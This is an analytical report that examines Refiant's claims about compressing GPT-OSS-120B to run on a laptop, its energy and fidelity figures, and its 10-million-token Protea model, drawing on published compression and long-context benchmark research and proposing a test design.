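Layers interact, so measuring the damage from compressing each one alone and adding up the results can be misleading, although it would take less computation. In *EvoPress*, Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024) removed some blocks from Llama-3-8B, which raised its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on Wikipedia text from 5.5 to 188. When they removed the same blocks and several others, perplexity was only 24.

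Their search first compresses every layer to every available level and stores the results, so it can assemble any candidate quickly. It then makes small swaps, compressing one layer more and another less to keep the total size constant. To score a candidate, it measures how much the predicted probabilities differ from those of the original model. It tests each candidate on a little text, and only the best go on to longer tests. The winner replaces the current model if it scores better.

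Evolutionary search is a credible tool for a small company. In a small case with 8,008 possible combinations, it found the best one after 56 evaluations. On a harder task, Sieberling and colleagues compressed Llama-3-8B to an average of 3 bits per weight. The model's average score on five sets of questions fell from 68.6 to 60.2 with equal bit widths, but only to 64.3 with the widths the search found. Such a search took five to six hours for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card.

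A genetic search can still optimise the wrong thing. Anand ran one ten times on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, scoring 500 allocations each time. The best type of search lowered perplexity on news articles by about 6% on average without using more storage. On 400 science questions, however, a model from that search answered 156 correctly, against 163 for the model with 4 bits throughout. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the better text prediction brought no measurable gain in answering questions.

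### Swarm optimisation

Particle swarm optimisation, which dates from 1995, moves a group of candidates, called particles, through the space of possible solutions. Each particle has a position and a velocity. The algorithm records the best position each particle has visited and shares the best position found by any particle with the whole group.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Swarms*, applied this to language models. A particle's position x is a model's full set of weights, or the weights of a small add-on to it. At each step, the method updates the velocity v and then the position:

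v ← [a·v + b(p − x) + c(g − x) − d(w − x)] ÷ (a + b + c + d)

x ← x + λv

Here p is the particle's own best position, while g and w are the best and worst positions in the group so far. The weights a, b, c and d include a random factor, and λ sets the step length. Suppose there is only one dimension and all four weights are equal. A particle at 2 with velocity 1, a personal best of 3, a group best of 8 and a group worst of 0 gets a new velocity of (1 + 1 + 6 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2.5. With λ at 1, it moves to 4.5.

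Feng and colleagues started with ten versions of Google's Gemma-7B, each trained further on different data. Across nine sets of test questions, the swarm beat 12 other ways of combining the models by 13.3% on average, using as few as 200 examples to guide each search. On mathematical word problems, it scored 45.9%, compared with 35.4% for the best alternative.

This method improves a model without making it smaller. A developer could use a swarm for compression by letting each particle's position represent a list of bit widths, moving the particles through fractional values and rounding the result. Refiant may do something similar, or it may use the swarm during retraining.

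### The laptop demonstration

Refiant announced in April 2026 that it had compressed GPT-OSS-120B, which normally needs at least 80 GB of memory, to run on a MacBook Pro with 12 GB. According to the announcement in Ethical Marketing News, the compressed model kept 95% to 99% of its "fidelity" and ran alongside a second AI model on the same laptop. The company claimed that energy use fell by over 80%. The compression took four hours and used no cloud computing, and the results dated from the end of 2025.

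This model could already run on a laptop. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists it as the strongest openly available model that a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory could run in October 2025. Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025) notes that laptops with that much memory can run models approaching 200 billion parameters. Refiant's achievement would be running the model with about a tenth of that memory.

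The July press release gives the laptop's memory as 18 GB, although SiliconANGLE still reported 12 GB on the same day. The laptop may have had 18 GB, with the model using 12 GB, which would leave 6 GB for the operating system and the second model. *POCKET*, which describes a compressed 35-billion-parameter model, includes tests on an 18 GB MacBook Pro, so such laptops do exist. Refiant has not explained the difference.

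Both the 12 GB and 18 GB figures are close to the limit of what compression can do. Spread across the model's 116.83 billion parameters, 12 GB allows about 0.8 bits per weight and 18 GB about 1.2, compared with an average of about 4.5 in OpenAI's original file. The weights would have even less room in practice, because the operating system and the KV cache also need some of the memory.

With 1 bit, a weight can take only two values, such as plus or minus an amount shared with neighbouring weights. Below 1 bit, the software cannot store each weight separately, so it has to encode weights in groups, using fewer patterns than there are combinations, or remove some weights. Bonsai, a published model, is near this limit. Based on the figures in *POCKET*, its 27 billion parameters take up 3.5 GB, or about 1.04 bits each. At the same rate, GPT-OSS-120B would need about 15 GB, which fits in 18 GB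 of memory but not in 12 GB.

Removing experts would save memory without reducing precision. At OpenAI's original precision, 12 GB would hold the parts of the model that every token uses and only 16 of the 128 experts in each layer, and 18 GB would leave room for 28 experts per layer. In *gpt oss 78B pruned experiment*, Myric removed far fewer experts from the same model, leaving about two thirds of the parameters. That version would still need about 44 GB at the original precision. Removing some experts and also lowering precision is more practical. Half of the experts at 2 bits per weight, with the shared parts at 4 bits, would need about 15 GB.

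The laptop could also have kept most of the model on its drive and loaded experts as needed, since each token uses only four per layer. Willison (2026), in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*, reports that Dan Woods used this approach to run a model with a 120 GB file on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory, at more than 5.5 tokens a second. *Open-source engine running Gemma 4 26B in 2 GB RAM* describes using the same approach to run a model with about 14 GB of weights on a MacBook Air with 8 GB of memory, at 5 to 6 tokens a second.

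For GPT-OSS-120B, the shared parts take up about 4.2 GB, and the experts for one token about 1.9 GB. Together they would fit in 12 GB at the original precision, with no loss of quality. The memory figure therefore doesn't show that Refiant compressed the model strongly. Refiant's statement that the model lost up to 5% of its fidelity suggests that the company changed the weights. The size of the compressed file would show how much it compressed the model.

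If the four-hour figure covers the whole process, it limits how much retraining could have taken place. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. A laptop that managed 10 trillion operations a second for four hours could train on fewer than 5 million tokens, whereas OpenAI trained the original model on trillions. Training on so few tokens could repair some of the damage from rounding, but it could not reteach the model much.

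Refiant also compared its compression ratio with that of Google's TurboQuant, which Refiant said reduces memory sixfold. Refiant's reduction from 80 GB to 12 GB is similar, but TurboQuant compresses the KV cache, while Refiant compressed the weights. Similar ratios therefore do not mean the two kinds of compression are equally difficult or equally useful for long inputs.

### What 95% to 99% fidelity could mean

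Refiant did not define fidelity. It might mean the share of the original model's test scores that the compressed model kept, or how often the two models chose the same next token. These are very different standards. If two models agree on 95% of tokens and their disagreements are independent, they would produce the same 100-token answer less than 1% of the time, though a different answer isn't necessarily worse.

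If Refiant meant test scores, the result would be impressive compared with published work. The models that Sieberling and colleagues compressed to 3 bits per weight kept between 94% and 98% of their average scores. Refiant would have matched or beaten this with less than half as many bits, assuming it kept all the weights in memory. This is not impossible, because larger models often tolerate compression better and Sieberling and colleagues did no retraining.

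The choice of test would make a large difference, however. OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, together with the 120-billion-parameter one. Its file is about 14 GB, and it can run on a machine with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI's own scores for the two models, at their highest reasoning setting, give a useful baseline:

| Test | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 92.5 | 91.7 | 99% |
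| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 62.4 | 60.7 | 97% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.0 | 85.3 | 95% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, no tools) | 80.1 | 71.5 | 89% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 14.9 | 10.9 | 73% |

The smaller model, which runs on an 18 GB laptop, gets 95% to 99% of the larger model's score on the first three tests. Refiant's compression would be more useful if it also kept 95% of the larger model's score on the last two, where knowledge matters more and the smaller model falls well behind. Refiant has not named its tests, so readers cannot tell from the fidelity figure whether compressing the larger model was better than choosing the smaller one.

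### The energy figure

According to the April announcement, the compressed model produced about 3,000 tokens per kilowatt-hour, which made it "up to 100 times" as energy-efficient as the same model on ordinary data centre hardware. IT-Online printed the same unit, so it probably came from Refiant rather than an editor. SiliconANGLE's April report gave 3,000 tokens per hour, which measures speed, not efficiency.

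VoLo Earth estimates that today's frontier models process roughly 150 to 370 tokens per watt-hour. Refiant's figure of 3,000 tokens per kilowatt-hour equals 3 tokens per watt-hour, which would make the laptop 50 to 120 times less efficient than those models. If Refiant meant 3,000 tokens per watt-hour, the laptop would be 8 to 20 times more efficient.

The table compares the three versions for a laptop that uses 30 watts, a reasonable figure for one under load.

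| Figure | Tokens per watt-hour | Speed at 30 watts | Compared with VoLo Earth's frontier range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 per kilowatt-hour | 3 | One token every 40 seconds | 50 to 120 times worse |
| 3,000 per hour | 100 | 0.8 tokens a second | 1.5 to 4 times worse |
| 3,000 per watt-hour | 3,000 | 25 tokens a second | 8 to 20 times better |

The third version is the most plausible, although this is an inference Refiant has not confirmed. *POCKET*'s compressed model generated 25.4 tokens a second on the 18 GB MacBook Pro, almost exactly the speed in the last row. That model reads about 0.66 GB of weights per token, and GPT-OSS-120B at 1.2 bits per weight would read about 0.8 GB, so a similar speed seems achievable.

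The printed unit also gives an absurd result for the data centre. If 3,000 tokens per kilowatt-hour were 100 times better than usual, the usual figure would be 30, and a 300-token answer would take 10 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 2,000-watt heater for five hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours in June 2025, a figure Willison quotes.

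VoLo Earth's range may also be too low, judging by Altman's figure. At 150 to 370 tokens per watt-hour, 0.34 watt-hours would produce only 51 to 126 tokens, which is short for a chatbot answer. If the average answer had 500 tokens, ChatGPT would have produced nearly 1,500 tokens per watt-hour. Refiant's laptop would then be about twice as efficient, not 8 to 20 times.

The claim of "up to 100 times" is harder to support under any of these interpretations. Data centres use energy more efficiently because one chip can serve many users together, reading the weights once for all of them. Tunguz, in *intelligence per watt*, a post about the Stanford study, says the cloud is 40% more energy-efficient than local hardware. A data centre chip that served only one user would be much less efficient. Refiant did not say how many users its comparison assumed.

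The company also claims an energy reduction of more than 80%, or a more than fivefold improvement. This is much more modest than its 100-fold claim, which would be a 99% reduction. The smaller claim roughly matches the memory saving, since 12 GB is 85% less than 80 GB. That makes some sense, because moving weights from memory to the processor accounts for much of the energy a model uses to generate text.

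Refiant said it took the measurements inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, to keep out interference. Interference would hardly explain a 100-fold difference, so the cage adds little support to the energy claim. It could, however, have helped show that the laptop was not sending the work to a server over a wireless connection.

### VoLo Earth's test

VoLo Earth organised its own test, which it presents as validation for its decision to invest. It worked with a senior engineer at a major cloud provider and with a partner firm, Voloridge, which supplied guidelines for measurement and evaluation. Gutta, Refiant's chief technology officer, ran the eight-hour session.

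VoLo Earth calls this independent benchmarking, but Refiant's own officer operated the system, and VoLo Earth had a financial interest in the company as its lead investor when it published the results. The benchmarking is still better evidence than the laptop demonstration because outside engineers were present, and an investor has good reason to look for faults before paying.

VoLo Earth reported that Refiant was 10 to 100 times as energy-efficient as three leading models "without sacrificing accuracy". It did not name the three models, the tasks or the model that Refiant had adapted. The choice of comparison could explain much of the advantage, since a small model uses far less energy than a large one even without compression.

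The system needed 3 to 6 GB of memory, compared with 64 to 80 GB for similar models. If the model was GPT-OSS-120B, that would be 0.2 to 0.4 bits per weight, far below the figures for the laptop demonstration. Removing nearly all the experts or loading them from the drive would be a more likely explanation than compressing every weight that far. The system may also have used a smaller model.

VoLo Earth reported that the system's "energy draw" rose by less than 8% when the context grew from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, and said a standard model's would have increased four to five times. The longer context is 7.8 times the length of the shorter one, so the result depends heavily on what the testers measured.

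If the measurement covers the energy for a complete request, the result is very hard to explain. Even a model whose work grows only in proportion to text length needs about 7.8 times as much energy to read 7.8 times as many tokens. To keep the increase below 8%, the system would have to use about 86% less energy per token. It could do this by skipping most of the text, as retrieval does, but not by processing every token the same way.

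More likely, the testers measured the energy used to write the answer after the model had read the text. VoLo Earth's estimate of a four- to fivefold increase for a standard model supports this. With 128,000 tokens in context, GPT-OSS-120B fetches about 5 GB of weights and 4.7 GB of KV cache for each new token. With 1 million tokens, it fetches the same weights and 37 GB of cache, so the total grows about 4.3 times. By the attention arithmetic for the same model, the computation for prefill, the stage when the model reads the text, would grow about 42 times, far more than VoLo Earth's estimate.

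"Draw" might also mean power in watts, as it often does for electrical devices. A laptop under full load uses about the same power whether a task takes one minute or eight. Its power draw could rise by less than 8% while its total energy use rose 7.8 times. In that case, the result would be weak evidence of the model's efficiency.

If the writing-stage explanation is right, the result would still be a real technical achievement. Fetching the full KV cache for each new token would use far more energy at 1 million tokens, so the system must have avoided it, perhaps with sparse attention or a fixed-size memory. The memory figure also suggests this, if it applies to the longest test. GPT-OSS-120B's cache takes about 37 KB per token, but 6 GB divided among a million tokens leaves at most 6 KB for each, even if none of the memory holds the model.

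### From the tested system to Protea

Neither Refiant nor VoLo Earth has said that the system in this test became Protea. The July release says only that Refiant "first applied these techniques to model compression", which implies that Protea uses related methods. The million-token test links the two more directly, because Protea's smallest version has a context window of 1 million tokens. It suggests that Refiant already had some way of handling long inputs when it still presented itself as a compression company.

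The test does not reach the lengths of the two larger versions, and measurements at only two lengths cannot show how energy use would grow beyond 1 million tokens. If it rose by 8% each time the text became 7.8 times as long, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens would add about 9%. If it rose by the same amount for each additional token, the increase would be about 76%. Either increase would be manageable for the writing stage, but a free public service also has to pay for reading the archive, and VoLo Earth gave no separate figure for that.

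The laptop results are even less informative about Protea, because users reach it through a website and its models need not fit on a laptop. Refiant has not said what hardware runs them. Strong compression could reduce the cost of the service, but it might also make the models worse at using a long text. VoLo Earth published no accuracy score for the million-token test, so it is unknown whether the system could answer questions about the text it accepted.

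## Whether a model uses everything it is given

Accepting a long input, finding one fact in it and reasoning over many facts scattered through it are separate abilities. A model can accept ten years of clinical trial records and still fail to find one patient's dose. It may also find the dose but be unable to tell whether patients on higher doses had more side effects, because the answer depends on facts from all over the archive. Refiant's claim of "full fidelity" seems to cover more than accepting the input, since the launch text in IT-Online describes the window as large enough to "hold and understand" up to five years of email.

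Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2026), who built a multilingual test for long inputs, argue that recalling a fact does not show that a model can reason over a long text. Models can also fail at longer tasks well before their context windows are full. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives the example of Vending Bench, in which models running a vending machine business sometimes lose large sums this way.

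### The original finding

The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from an experiment on much shorter texts. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave each model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. A search system chose the others because they were close to the question's subject. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different places in the list and measured how often the model answered correctly.

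These are the results for three of the models with 20 passages:

| Place of the passage with the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 68.6% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.5% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 55.0% |
| That passage alone | 88.3% | 76.1% | 83.4% |
| No passages | 56.1% | 48.3% | 35.0% |

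GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, showed the U-shaped pattern the paper is known for. It did slightly worse when the answer was in the tenth passage than when it was given no passages. GPT-4 scored higher in a smaller test but showed the same pattern. LongChat-13B mostly did better when the answer was near the start.

The score of Claude-1.3, from Anthropic, varied by only about 4 points with the position of the right passage. But even at the best position, it scored 16 points lower than when it had that passage alone. Liu and colleagues proposed that anyone who claims a model uses long inputs robustly should show little difference between its scores at the best and worst positions. That requirement is sensible, but a model can nearly meet it, as Claude-1.3 did, and still use a long text badly.

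Liu and colleagues also tested lookup alone, giving the models a list of up to 300 pairs of random codes and asking for the partner of one code. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect. The version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window got only 45.6% right when the pair was at the worst position in a list of 300.

That version used text no better than the ordinary one with a 4,000-token window. When an input fitted both windows, their scores were nearly identical at every position. This is a good reason not to treat a long window as evidence of good recall.

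The longest inputs in the Wikipedia test were about 4,400 tokens for the OpenAI models, and Protea's largest window is more than 2,000 times as long. Refiant described the effect as a limitation of windows of a million tokens or more, but the 2023 experiment cannot show what happens at that length. The results of newer tests are more complicated.

### Possible causes

The U-shape was a surprise because attention can in principle reach any token in the window equally well. Liu and colleagues compared it to people's tendency to remember the first and last items of a list best. They tested several possible explanations for the U-shape in models.

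One explanation is reading order. Tokens in most language models attend only to earlier ones, so if the question comes at the end, the model processes all the passages before it reaches the question. When the team put the question both before and after the text, every model became nearly perfect at looking up codes. But this made little difference on the Wikipedia questions, so reading order explains only part of the problem. Repeating the question is still an easy precaution for anyone using a long window.

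Another explanation is the length of the training texts. Flan-UL2, an older type of model whose input tokens can attend in both directions, varied by only 1.9 points across positions when the input was within its training length of 2,048 tokens. The U-shape appeared on longer inputs. This is a concern for any developer who stretches a model far beyond its training length, which is one way to reach 10 million tokens.

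Training a model to follow instructions, which usually come at the start of a text, turned out not to be the main reason it favours the start. MPT-30B, an open model, had a gap of nearly 10 points between its best and worst positions before such training, and about 4 points after it. Size also made a difference, as the smallest Llama 2 model favoured only the end of the text, while the two larger ones favoured both ends.

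*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) gives the explanation that is probably most useful to a developer. It proposes that ordinary training does too little to teach a model that important information can appear at any position. Its remedy is to train on questions whose answers lie in a segment of about 128 tokens somewhere in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and on questions that require combining two or more such segments. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B trained this way lost much less information from the middle of long texts.

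If that explanation is right, the effect is a learned tendency that training can correct, and Refiant could have corrected it. But training on texts of the full 10 million tokens would be expensive. One such text is as long as about 312 texts of 32,000 tokens, and with full attention it takes far more computation to process than all of them combined.

### Needle tests and RULER

The best-known test of long inputs is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text on other subjects (the haystack) and asks the model about it. In an example from *Context Rot* (2025), a study by Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, the haystack is a collection of essays. The needle is a statement that a college classmate's best writing tip was to write every week, and the tester asks for the classmate's best writing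 advice.

The test is easy to run at any length, and it can show that a model has not dropped part of the input. But a model can pass by matching words, because the question and the needle share most of their words and nothing else in the text resembles them. NoLiMa is a harder version that removes this overlap. In one example, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. Answering it requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki. This is closer to real use, although a wrong answer might come from not knowing that fact rather than from missing the sentence.

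RULER, which Nvidia researchers published in 2024, has 13 tasks. Eight are variations on the needle test, some with several needles. In another, the model must find every variable that equals 48213 from a chain of assignments hidden in filler, such as X1 = 48213, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2. It has to follow the whole chain, which takes more than one lookup, but it can do so by matching names exactly, without understanding the text. Much of RULER is artificial in this way, which makes it easy to score but not much like an insurer's claims files.

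An average over RULER's tasks can also hide a serious weakness. Subquadratic's model scored 92.6% at 4 million tokens. If the company used all 13 tasks and weighted them equally, the model could have reached that average with twelve perfect scores and about 4% on the remaining task. There is no reason to think it did, but the average alone cannot rule it out, so developers should publish the score for each task.

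### Position matters less, length still matters

By 2024, the weak spot was sometimes at the start of the input rather than the middle. *HELMET* (2024) describes tests with facts at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The models generally did best with text near the end, and in long inputs they often did worse with a fact at the start than with one in the middle. A test that compared the middle with the average of the start and end might therefore miss weakness at the start.

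Chroma's July 2025 study covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The team ran its needle tests with eight input lengths and 11 needle positions, and found no notable difference between positions. The position effect that Refiant claims to have solved had already become hard to detect in leading models on simple lookups a year before Protea.

Longer inputs reduced accuracy in all of Chroma's experiments. In the needle tests, the team kept the question and the needle the same and added only irrelevant text, so the question itself did not become harder. Accuracy fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question.

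Chroma also tested near-misses, writing four for the question about writing advice, including one about a professor's tip and one about the classmate's worst advice. Adding one near-miss lowered accuracy, and adding all four lowered it further. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Real archives are full of near-misses, such as earlier drafts of a contract or claims by two people with the same name, and an archive ten times as long probably contains many more.

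All 18 models also did better when the filler was shuffled sentences than when it was coherent essays. Chroma has no explanation for this, but the result suggests that tests with jumbled filler make models look better than they would on a real archive.

A more realistic part of the study used 306 questions about chat histories averaging about 113,000 tokens. Each model answered once with the full history and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All of them did much better with the short version. One question was how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not include the dates, although it did.

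Position still mattered in another experiment, in which the models had to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. They were most likely to put the different word in the right place if it came near the start.

Chroma has a commercial reason to show that long inputs are unreliable, since its software helps developers send models less text. But it published its code and was careful to change one thing at a time in the study. The study's age is the larger limitation, because long-context performance improved a great deal in the following year.

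### MRCR and recent scores

Developers now often report scores on MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), a test that gives a model a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests. For example, a user might ask for eight poems about penguins, with stories, essays and other poems in between, and then ask for an exact copy of the sixth penguin poem. A model that recognised all eight but could not keep track of their order would have a one-in-eight chance of choosing the right poem.

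The eight-needle version is much harder than finding one unusual sentence, because the other seven poems closely resemble the correct one. But the model still only has to reproduce text that is already in the conversation. It does not have to interpret the poems or draw a conclusion from all of them, so even a perfect score would not show how well it reasons over an archive.

Scores have risen quickly. According to AI Central's *The million token models*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on the second version of MRCR at 1 million tokens in early 2026, and a Gemini model scored 26.3%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported these results for the eight-needle test:

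| Input length | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges", which seems fair for this kind of recall. Astra's score limits how large any position effect could be. Suppose the requested items were spread evenly through the text and Astra scored 100% in the first and last thirds. To average 96.3%, it would have to score about 89% in the middle third. The same calculation gives 21% for Sol, so its average is consistent with a severe problem in the middle.

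Figures from different developers do not give a reliable ranking. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) found that developers had used several versions of both the needle test and MRCR, including an internal Google version that outsiders could not run. OpenAI left the Claude and Gemini columns blank for this test and reported each model's best score at any level of effort. Astra's results may also no longer be the highest, since OpenAI has announced a successor in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

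The scores show why effective context length, the longest input at which a model still performs a stated task to a stated standard, is a better measure than the advertised window. On MRCR, Sol's effective length is about 512,000 tokens if the standard is 90% and about 1 million if it is 70%. Astra meets both standards up to 1 million tokens, which is its entire window according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Effective length depends just as much on the task. AI Central notes that most models in the HELMET tests got worse at summarising beyond 32,000 tokens. Protea's effective length is unknown for any task.

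Refiant launched Protea on the premise that the most capable models struggle beyond a few hundred thousand tokens. Sol's drop to 73.8% gives that some support, but Astra's 96.3%, two months after the launch, shows that the premise no longer held for recall of this kind. None of these scores is for an input longer than 1 million tokens, so they do not show how a rival would perform with an input as long as Protea's largest.

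### A benchmark with 10 million tokens

One public benchmark, BEAM, does reach that length. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025). It consists of 100 artificial conversations between a user and an AI assistant on subjects such as programming, health, investment and travel. The conversations range from about 100,000 to 10 million tokens, and the longest contain more than 10,000 user messages on average.

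Language models wrote the conversations from detailed plans. For the 10-million-token versions, the team linked ten plans into one story, with the same family members throughout and new acquaintances appearing over time. This makes the text more coherent than a set of unrelated chats.

Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. The abilities include finding a fact, combining several facts, putting events in order, noticing contradictions and declining to answer when the information is missing. Another is keeping up with changes. For example, a user planning a trip might give one departure date early on and a different one much later. When asked for the date, the model should give the second one.

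Human reviewers checked the questions and divided most ideal answers into small points. Another language model then scored each point 0, 0.5 or 1. For questions about the order of events, the score also depended on whether the sequence was right.

The team tested four models in two ways. In one, the model received as much of the conversation as it could take. In the other, a search system gave it the five exchanges that best matched the question. The table shows average scores out of 100, first for direct reading and then for search.

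| Conversation length | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-4-Maverick | Gemini-2.0-flash | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 28.0 / 26.9 | 24.0 / 32.3 | 24.2 / 28.0 | 23.9 / 30.9 |
| 500,000 tokens | 20.0 / 29.1 | 28.3 / 33.0 | 25.7 / 26.7 | 19.4 / 31.4 |
| 1 million tokens | 19.3 / 28.5 | 25.9 / 30.7 | 19.9 / 27.1 | 19.1 / 30.2 |
| 10 million tokens | 13.3 / 21.1 | 10.4 / 24.9 | 12.2 / 21.6 | 10.9 / 21.8 |

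The sharp fall in direct reading at 10 million tokens, in the bottom row, shows what happens when a model doesn't receive most of an archive, rather than when it uses the archive badly. None of the four models could accept that much text, so each received only the most recent part that fitted its window. For the three with 1-million-token windows, that was about a tenth of the conversation. Qwen2.5-32B was limited to 128,000 tokens in this test, so it would not have received most of the text even at 500,000 tokens.

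Between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, where the other three models could read everything, the decline was modest. Llama-4-Maverick actually scored slightly higher at 1 million than at 100,000. The conversations at each length were different, so some may simply have been easier. Its results for separate abilities are more revealing:

| Llama-4-Maverick, direct reading | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
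|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | 51.0 | 60.8 | 48.9 | 7.5 |
| Combining several facts | 15.2 | 21.9 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Resolving a contradiction | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

At 1 million tokens, the model scored nearly three times as high on finding a fact as on combining several. It almost never handled contradictions correctly, even in the shortest conversations, so length was not the main obstacle. A company would therefore learn little from a needle test about whether the model could find conflicting terms in its contracts.

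The averages also give credit for declining to answer some questions. At 10 million tokens, Gemini-2.0-flash scored 75 on questions it was supposed to decline, but averaged about 5 on the other nine abilities.

Tavakoli and colleagues built LIGHT to improve these scores by combining search with the latest exchanges and running notes on important facts. At 1 million tokens, it raised the four models' scores to between 28 and 34. At 10 million, they scored between 19 and 27, which was better than with search alone for every model except Gemini. Removing the notes, search or another component noticeably lowered performance at 10 million tokens.

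BEAM has weaknesses too. The pattern of scores implies that it includes only ten conversations of 10 million tokens. That gives 20 questions per ability, so the margin of error can be more than 20 points. The conversations were also too long for the reviewers to read in full, so they read selections from the beginning, middle and end, and could have missed a passage that changed the correct answer. The four models are well behind those of late 2026, so their low scores are weak evidence of how a newer model would do.

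Tavakoli and colleagues released the benchmark's conversations and questions nine months before Protea's launch, so Refiant could have used them to test its 10-million-token model. Testing it on the ten longest conversations would have produced 200 answers and a result that others could check.

### A test of Protea

Protea has no known published score on BEAM or any other test. A tester could settle most of the "lost in the middle" claim by asking the same questions with the evidence at the start, middle and end of inputs of 1, 5 and 10 million tokens.

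The questions should require a little reasoning but be easy when the model has only the relevant text. For example, the tester could add two invented statements to the archive: "Dr Okafor's trial used batch K-17" and "The warehouse stored batch K-17 at 9 degrees." The question would be how cold the warehouse kept the medicine for Dr Okafor's trial. The tester should also add similar statements about other doctors and batches, so that the model cannot succeed by finding the only temperature in the archive.

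An archive of unpublished reports would be better filler than random sentences, because coherent text makes the test harder and the model will not have seen the reports in training. The shorter inputs should be parts of the longest one. The tester should search the archive for accidental answers before starting.

All the inputs should go to the 10-million-token version of Protea. Otherwise, a change in accuracy could come from a difference between the versions instead of the length of the input.

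#### How many questions

Suppose Protea answers 95% of questions correctly when the evidence is at the start and 80% when it is in the middle. The number of questions needed at each position to detect that difference is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.80)² ≈ 72.3

which rounds up to 73. The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%. The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The second bracket measures how much the two scores vary by luck. Smaller differences require many more questions:

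| Accuracy at the start | Accuracy in the middle | Questions per position |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 33 |
| 95% | 80% | 73 |
| 95% | 85% | 138 |
| 95% | 90% | 432 |

This formula assumes different questions at each position. Reusing the same questions usually makes the test more sensitive, because the tester can count how many answers change from right to wrong when only the position changes. Testing all three pairs of positions at all three lengths makes nine comparisons, and one could easily look significant by chance. A strict correction would raise the number of questions needed from 73 to about 121.

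With 73 questions, three positions and three lengths, Protea would have to give 657 answers. If each one had its own input, the service would process about 3.5 billion tokens. That would cost around $35,000 at the $10 per million input tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra. Protea is free, but a visitor to the website might run into usage limits or long waits.

The tester can reduce the number of files to nine by planting the evidence for all 73 questions in each one. At each length, the first file would have the evidence for a third of the questions at the start, a third in the middle and a third at the end. The other two files would rotate these groups. Each question should still go into a new conversation so that earlier answers do not help the model.

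#### Reading the results

The test also needs two short comparisons. Giving Protea only the two relevant statements and the near-misses shows how well it answers without a long text. Giving it only the question shows how often it guesses correctly.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nearly the same accuracy as with the short text, at every position and length | Protea uses the full window well for this type of question |
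| Lower accuracy in the middle than at the start and end | The "lost in the middle" problem remains |
| Equal accuracy at every position, but much lower at 10 million tokens | Position no longer matters, but length does |
| No better than guessing at the start of the longest input | The service may be dropping the oldest text |

A further round should put one of the two statements near the start of the archive and the other near the end, which would add 219 answers. If Protea scores 95% when the statements are close together and 80% when they are millions of tokens apart, it can find facts but has trouble connecting them. Questions that depend on dozens of statements would be even harder, and closer to what an insurer would ask about years of claims.

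A test that found no difference could still have missed a small one. If Protea scored 95% at both the start and the middle, with 73 questions at each position, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points either way. That result would rule out a drop as large as GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 2023, but ruling out a drop of more than about 3 points would take around 400 questions per position.

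## Whether Protea was the first or the largest

Protea's 10-million-token window was among the longest open to the public in July 2026, but it was not the first of that length. Meta had released a model that anyone could download, with the same stated window, 15 months earlier. Refiant may still have been the first to offer a hosted service that lets anyone send 10 million tokens without installing a model or waiting for approval.

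### What counts as available

The advertised window is the length a developer states for a model. The served window is the length a particular service lets users send, and it can be shorter. OpenAI lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra but a maximum input of 922,000, which leaves 128,000 for the answer. Refiant did not say whether Protea's 10 million tokens include the answer.

"Publicly available" is also ambiguous. A developer can publish a model's weights, so that anyone with enough hardware, including the memory for long inputs, can download and run it. A developer can also run the model as a hosted service that people use over the internet. That service may be open to everyone or in private beta, where the company chooses who gets access.

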